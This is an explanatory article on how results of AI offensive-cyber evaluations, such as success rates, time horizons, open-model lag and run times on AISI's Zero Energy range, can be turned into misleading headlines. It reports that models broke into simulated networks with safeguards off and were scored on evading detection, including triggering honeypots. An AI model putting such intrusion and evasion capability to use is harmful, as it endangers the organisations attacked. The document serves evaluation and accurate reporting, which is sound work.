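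Agents that always succeed may also differ in how much attention they attract. Zero Energy wasn't a full test of this because nobody was there to respond. *AgentCyberRange*, a set of open ranges from June 2026, includes defences that react to an intruder. The leading agents of the time set off its honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch attackers, and left other warning signs. They also missed hidden ways in, and their results varied from run to run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are more capable than those agents, but their perfect record against an unwatched network doesn't show that they are harder to detect. An evaluator could count the alarms that agents and human testers each trigger on the same range before reaching the goal.

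## How can the same results support different headlines?

A headline about AI hacking may give a share of tasks, a length of task or a number of months. All three figures can be correct and come from the same results, yet leave very different impressions.

### Forty tasks and two agents

Suppose an evaluator has 40 hacking tasks, ten at each of four lengths, measured by how long human experts take to complete them. Agent A came out in January and agent B in July. Each agent attempts every task once, with the same token budget.

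| Expert's time | Solved by agent A | Solved by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 30 minutes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 8 hours | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All tasks | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Agent A solves half of the two-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is two hours. Agent B solves 80% of the two-hour tasks and 40% of the eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is between two and eight hours. On the kind of curve METR uses, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles. For agent B, it falls from 1.386 at two hours to −0.405 at eight hours, two doublings later. It reaches zero, which means a 50% success rate, after 1.547 doublings, so agent B's horizon is about 5.8 hours.

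Anyone writing about agent B could choose from at least six accurate claims.

| Claim about agent B | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its success rate is 17.5 percentage points higher | 80% against 62.5% |
| It solves 28% more tasks | 32 against 25 |
| It fails about half as often | 8 failures against 15 |
| It can handle tasks nearly three times as long | 5.8 hours against 2 hours |
| It solves four times as many of the longest tasks | 4 against 1 |
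| AI hacking ability is doubling in under four months | 1.547 doublings between January and July |

Suppose the evaluator drops the short tasks because they have become too easy, and uses ten two-hour tasks and thirty eight-hour tasks. If each agent keeps its success rate at each length, agent A solves five of the two-hour tasks and three of the eight-hour tasks, for a score of 20%. Agent B solves eight of the two-hour tasks and twelve of the eight-hour tasks, for a score of 50%. The horizons are still 2 and 5.8 hours, because the success rates at each length haven't changed.

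With the new mix, agent B's lead grows from 17.5 to 30 percentage points. But a reader who compared agent A's score on the old tasks with agent B's on the new ones would see a fall from 62.5% to 50% and conclude that agents had got worse.

### Levelling off or taking off

The choice between a percentage and a horizon also affects how progress looks over time. Suppose each new agent has twice the horizon of the one before, and they all take the original 40-task test. As with agent A, each doubling of task length divides an agent's odds of success by three.

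| 50% time horizon | Expected success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 62% | – |
| 4 hours | 74% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 85% | 11 |
| 16 hours | 93% | 8 |
| 32 hours | 97% | 4 |
| 64 hours | 99% | 2 |

Each new agent has three times the previous agent's odds of success on any given task, so every step is the same improvement. A chart of the success rates still flattens out, as if progress were ending. A chart of the horizons in hours curves sharply upwards, because the first step adds 2 hours and the last adds 32. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons form a straight line.

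A success rate can't go above 100%, so it has to flatten as agents improve, and a score of 99% doesn't show how an agent would do on harder tasks. A time horizon has no upper limit, but it can make an agent sound more dependable than it is. The last agent in the table has a 64-hour horizon but still fails about 4% of the eight-hour tasks. That horizon is eight times as long as the longest task, so it depends entirely on the curve continuing in the same way beyond eight hours.

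Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, could also support different headlines. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who saw only those scores might report a modest improvement. But on AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

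A flat percentage can also mean that an ability really has stalled. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's challenges in evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Both scores are far below 100%, so the limit on scores can't explain the lack of progress.

### How many months behind?

A lag is the number of months by which one group of models trails another. If a free model, C, comes out in June and solves exactly the tasks that agent A solved in January, it is five months behind. Both would score 20% on the harder mix of tasks, and the lag would still be five months.

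A lag therefore doesn't depend much on the mix of tasks, but it also doesn't show how capable either model is, since a five-month lag can separate two weak models or two dangerous ones. The lag is also correct only for the month model C appears. If nobody has released a better free model by September, the best free model will then match what agent A could do eight months earlier.

In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind leading closed ones. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison used AISI's cyber ranges and its selection of 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

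The figure of 4 to 7 months combines two results for one model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and is not a margin of error. On the self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

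AISI's opening summary applies the lag of 4 to 7 months to DeepSeek V4-Pro as well, which doesn't fit the results on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the self-contained tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models at hacking, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag there must be more than seven months.

A lag that shrinks in months doesn't necessarily shrink in ability, because the leading models may be improving faster. If their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model 4 to 7 months behind can. At AISI's older estimate of one doubling every 8 months, the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, so on those figures the gap in task length has widened slightly. But AISI's faster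 trend starts in late 2024, so it also covers 2025. If horizons were already doubling every 4.7 months then, the earlier gap was a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 and has since narrowed. Knowing the lag in months is therefore not enough to tell whether the gap in ability has widened or narrowed.

AISI's comparison gives every model the same number of tokens, but attackers budget in money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only 28 cents, so the same money would buy about 45 times as many solves with DeepSeek. With equal spending, the open models' lag would probably be shorter, at least on tasks where extra attempts help. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

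AISI presents the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The large advances from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have brought open models to the same level between August and November. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because the lag it measured doesn't show whether open models will reproduce those advances.

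Attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up, though. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed the spread of hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. None of the weaknesses attacked were new. For attacks like these, the price of an adequate model may matter more than how far it trails the best one.

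### A doubling time in the press

AISI's post on time horizons includes a good example of how to state one in full. It names the AI model and gives the test set-up, the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the 80% success rate and the 16 minutes a human expert would need. It limits the estimate to tasks similar to those in AISI's own suite. AISI describes its exponential trend as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law.

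The post's opening shortens the claim to task lengths "doubling every few months" and omits the success rate and token limit. Journalists who summarised the post kept different parts of the full claim.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* kept the most detail, including the 80% success rate, the token limit and AISI's uncertainty about whether the newest models had started a faster trend. But it describes time horizons as estimates of how long AI systems can complete tasks autonomously, which a reader could easily take to mean how long the agent works. The headline also calls AISI's fitted trend a projection, although AISI had said it wasn't one.

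ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the length of the tasks newer models could complete "had doubled" in 4.7 months. AISI had estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months, on average, since late 2024. Over 15 months, that rate amounts to more than three doublings, or about a ninefold increase. ITPro's version sounds like a sudden leap, but it describes much less progress than AISI found. The article does give the success rate, the token limit and several other cautions further down.

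CSO Online (2026) changed both the quantity measured and the type of task when it reported AISI's results. It said the "difficulty" of tasks was doubling, but AISI measured how long tasks take people, and there is no unit in which difficulty could double. It also introduced the results as progress in "end-to-end, multi-stage penetration tests", although the tasks behind the trend were self-contained exercises, not multi-stage attacks.

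The Decoder's headline on the Lyptus study was that offensive capabilities are doubling every six months. That rounds the 5.7-month doubling time for the period since 2024. Measured from 2019, the doubling time is 9.8 months. The recent figure better reflects the current pace, but the headline should have included the start date. "Capabilities" is also too broad a word for task length at a 50% success rate.

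### The five-hour run

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its results for Zero Energy. Many reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (5 hours and 18 minutes) rather than its median time (15.4 hours).

Constantin put five hours in the headline, mentioned the fastest run in the opening sentence, and gave the median further down. The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, also omits that this was the best of 12 runs. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) credits The Guardian for the figure and presents it simply as the time and cost of completing the test.

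A Polish headline changed the claim further. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." AISI had tested a pre-release model with its safeguards off, not the public ChatGPT, and the network belonged to a fictional company. Contrasting hours with months also makes the test sound like a race between AI and people, but no human hacker took part.

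The fastest time also depends on how often AISI ran the test. To illustrate roughly, suppose run times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 15.4 hours, and the fastest of 12 runs typically takes 5.3 hours. The fastest of three runs would then typically take about nine hours, and the fastest of 100 would take about three hours. More runs would therefore have produced a more alarming headline about the same model, without changing the expected median.

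GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about 5 hours, and its median was about 15. That difference may not matter much to a company deciding how quickly it must respond to an intruder, since either attack could be over before the next working day ends. It matters more when comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra looks eight times faster than GPT-6 Astra if its fastest run is compared with the older model's median of 42.6 hours, but 2.8 times faster if the medians are compared.

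Other reports used the success rate, which can also mislead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described 12 runs as 12 tests, so readers could reasonably imagine 12 different networks. The headline of the AFP story in Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), has no number. It is less striking than "five hours" but gives a more accurate impression, because the main result was that two models could solve the range.

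The word "hardened" can also describe different targets. Zorz called Zero Energy a hardened range, which is fair, since its design had passed a security review. Irregular concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible because the targets were different, but a reader who saw only the headlines might think one of the evaluators was wrong.

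### What officials did with the results

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. The title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), contains no hours or percentages. In the summary line, the NCSC tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

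The result supports the call to reassess risk, and would do so even if the fastest run had taken 15 hours. It is weaker support for the advice to expose fewer systems to the internet, because the models in effect started inside the network. The attacks the NCSC had reported in November, in which AI helped intruders exploit familiar weaknesses, are better support for that advice.

AISI used the results to support a claim that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own safety framework. One criterion is whether a model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. According to Thesis9, AISI considers its results evidence that the model can do this. A threshold claim needs only a convincing demonstration, so the definition of a hardened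 target matters much more to it than the median time or the exact success rate.

Officials also make forecasts in months. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI had used similar words in May, when it wrote that task lengths had doubled "on the order of months, not years". But AISI was describing past growth, and a doubling time of five months doesn't mean that a particular danger is five months away. AISI added that its evidence couldn't show when AI would reach any particular threshold or how it would perform against defended systems.

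Martin reports that by early November, software companies were fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. The NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Martin's report, because attackers can switch to AI tools without the total number of successful break-ins growing at the same rate.

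### What a claim has to state

Each kind of claim needs different details before a reader can interpret it. The examples below use the invented agents where possible.

| Kind of claim | Details it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The number of tasks at each level of difficulty, the budget, the attempts per task, and whether one success in several attempts is enough | Agent B solved 32 of 40 tasks in one attempt each, including 4 of the 10 that take experts eight hours |
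| Time horizon | The success rate, whose time it is, how much of that time was measured, the budget and the longest task | Agent B has an even chance on tasks that take timed experts about 5.8 hours, in a test with tasks of up to eight hours |
| Doubling time | The start and end dates, the models included, the success rate and the budget | The 50% horizon nearly tripled between agent A in January and agent B in July, on the same tasks and budget |
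| Lag | Both models, their release dates, the test on which they match, and whether they had equal tokens or equal money | Free model C, from June, solved the same 25 of 40 tasks as agent A, from January, with equal tokens |
| Speed | The median as well as the fastest time, the number of runs, any failures and the starting conditions | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on one simulated network, in a median of 15.4 hours and at best 5.3, with safeguards off and some internal access |

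Success rates and horizons also need a margin of error, especially when they depend on a few long tasks. With a different set of ten eight-hour tasks, Agent B could easily have succeeded on two or six instead of four. Its horizon would have been 4 hours with two successes and about 14 hours, well beyond the longest task, with six.

Few of these details fit in a headline, but one or two words can prevent the worst misunderstandings. "AI typically breaks into test network in 15 hours" is as short as the headlines that appeared, and it gives the median time and identifies the network as a test.
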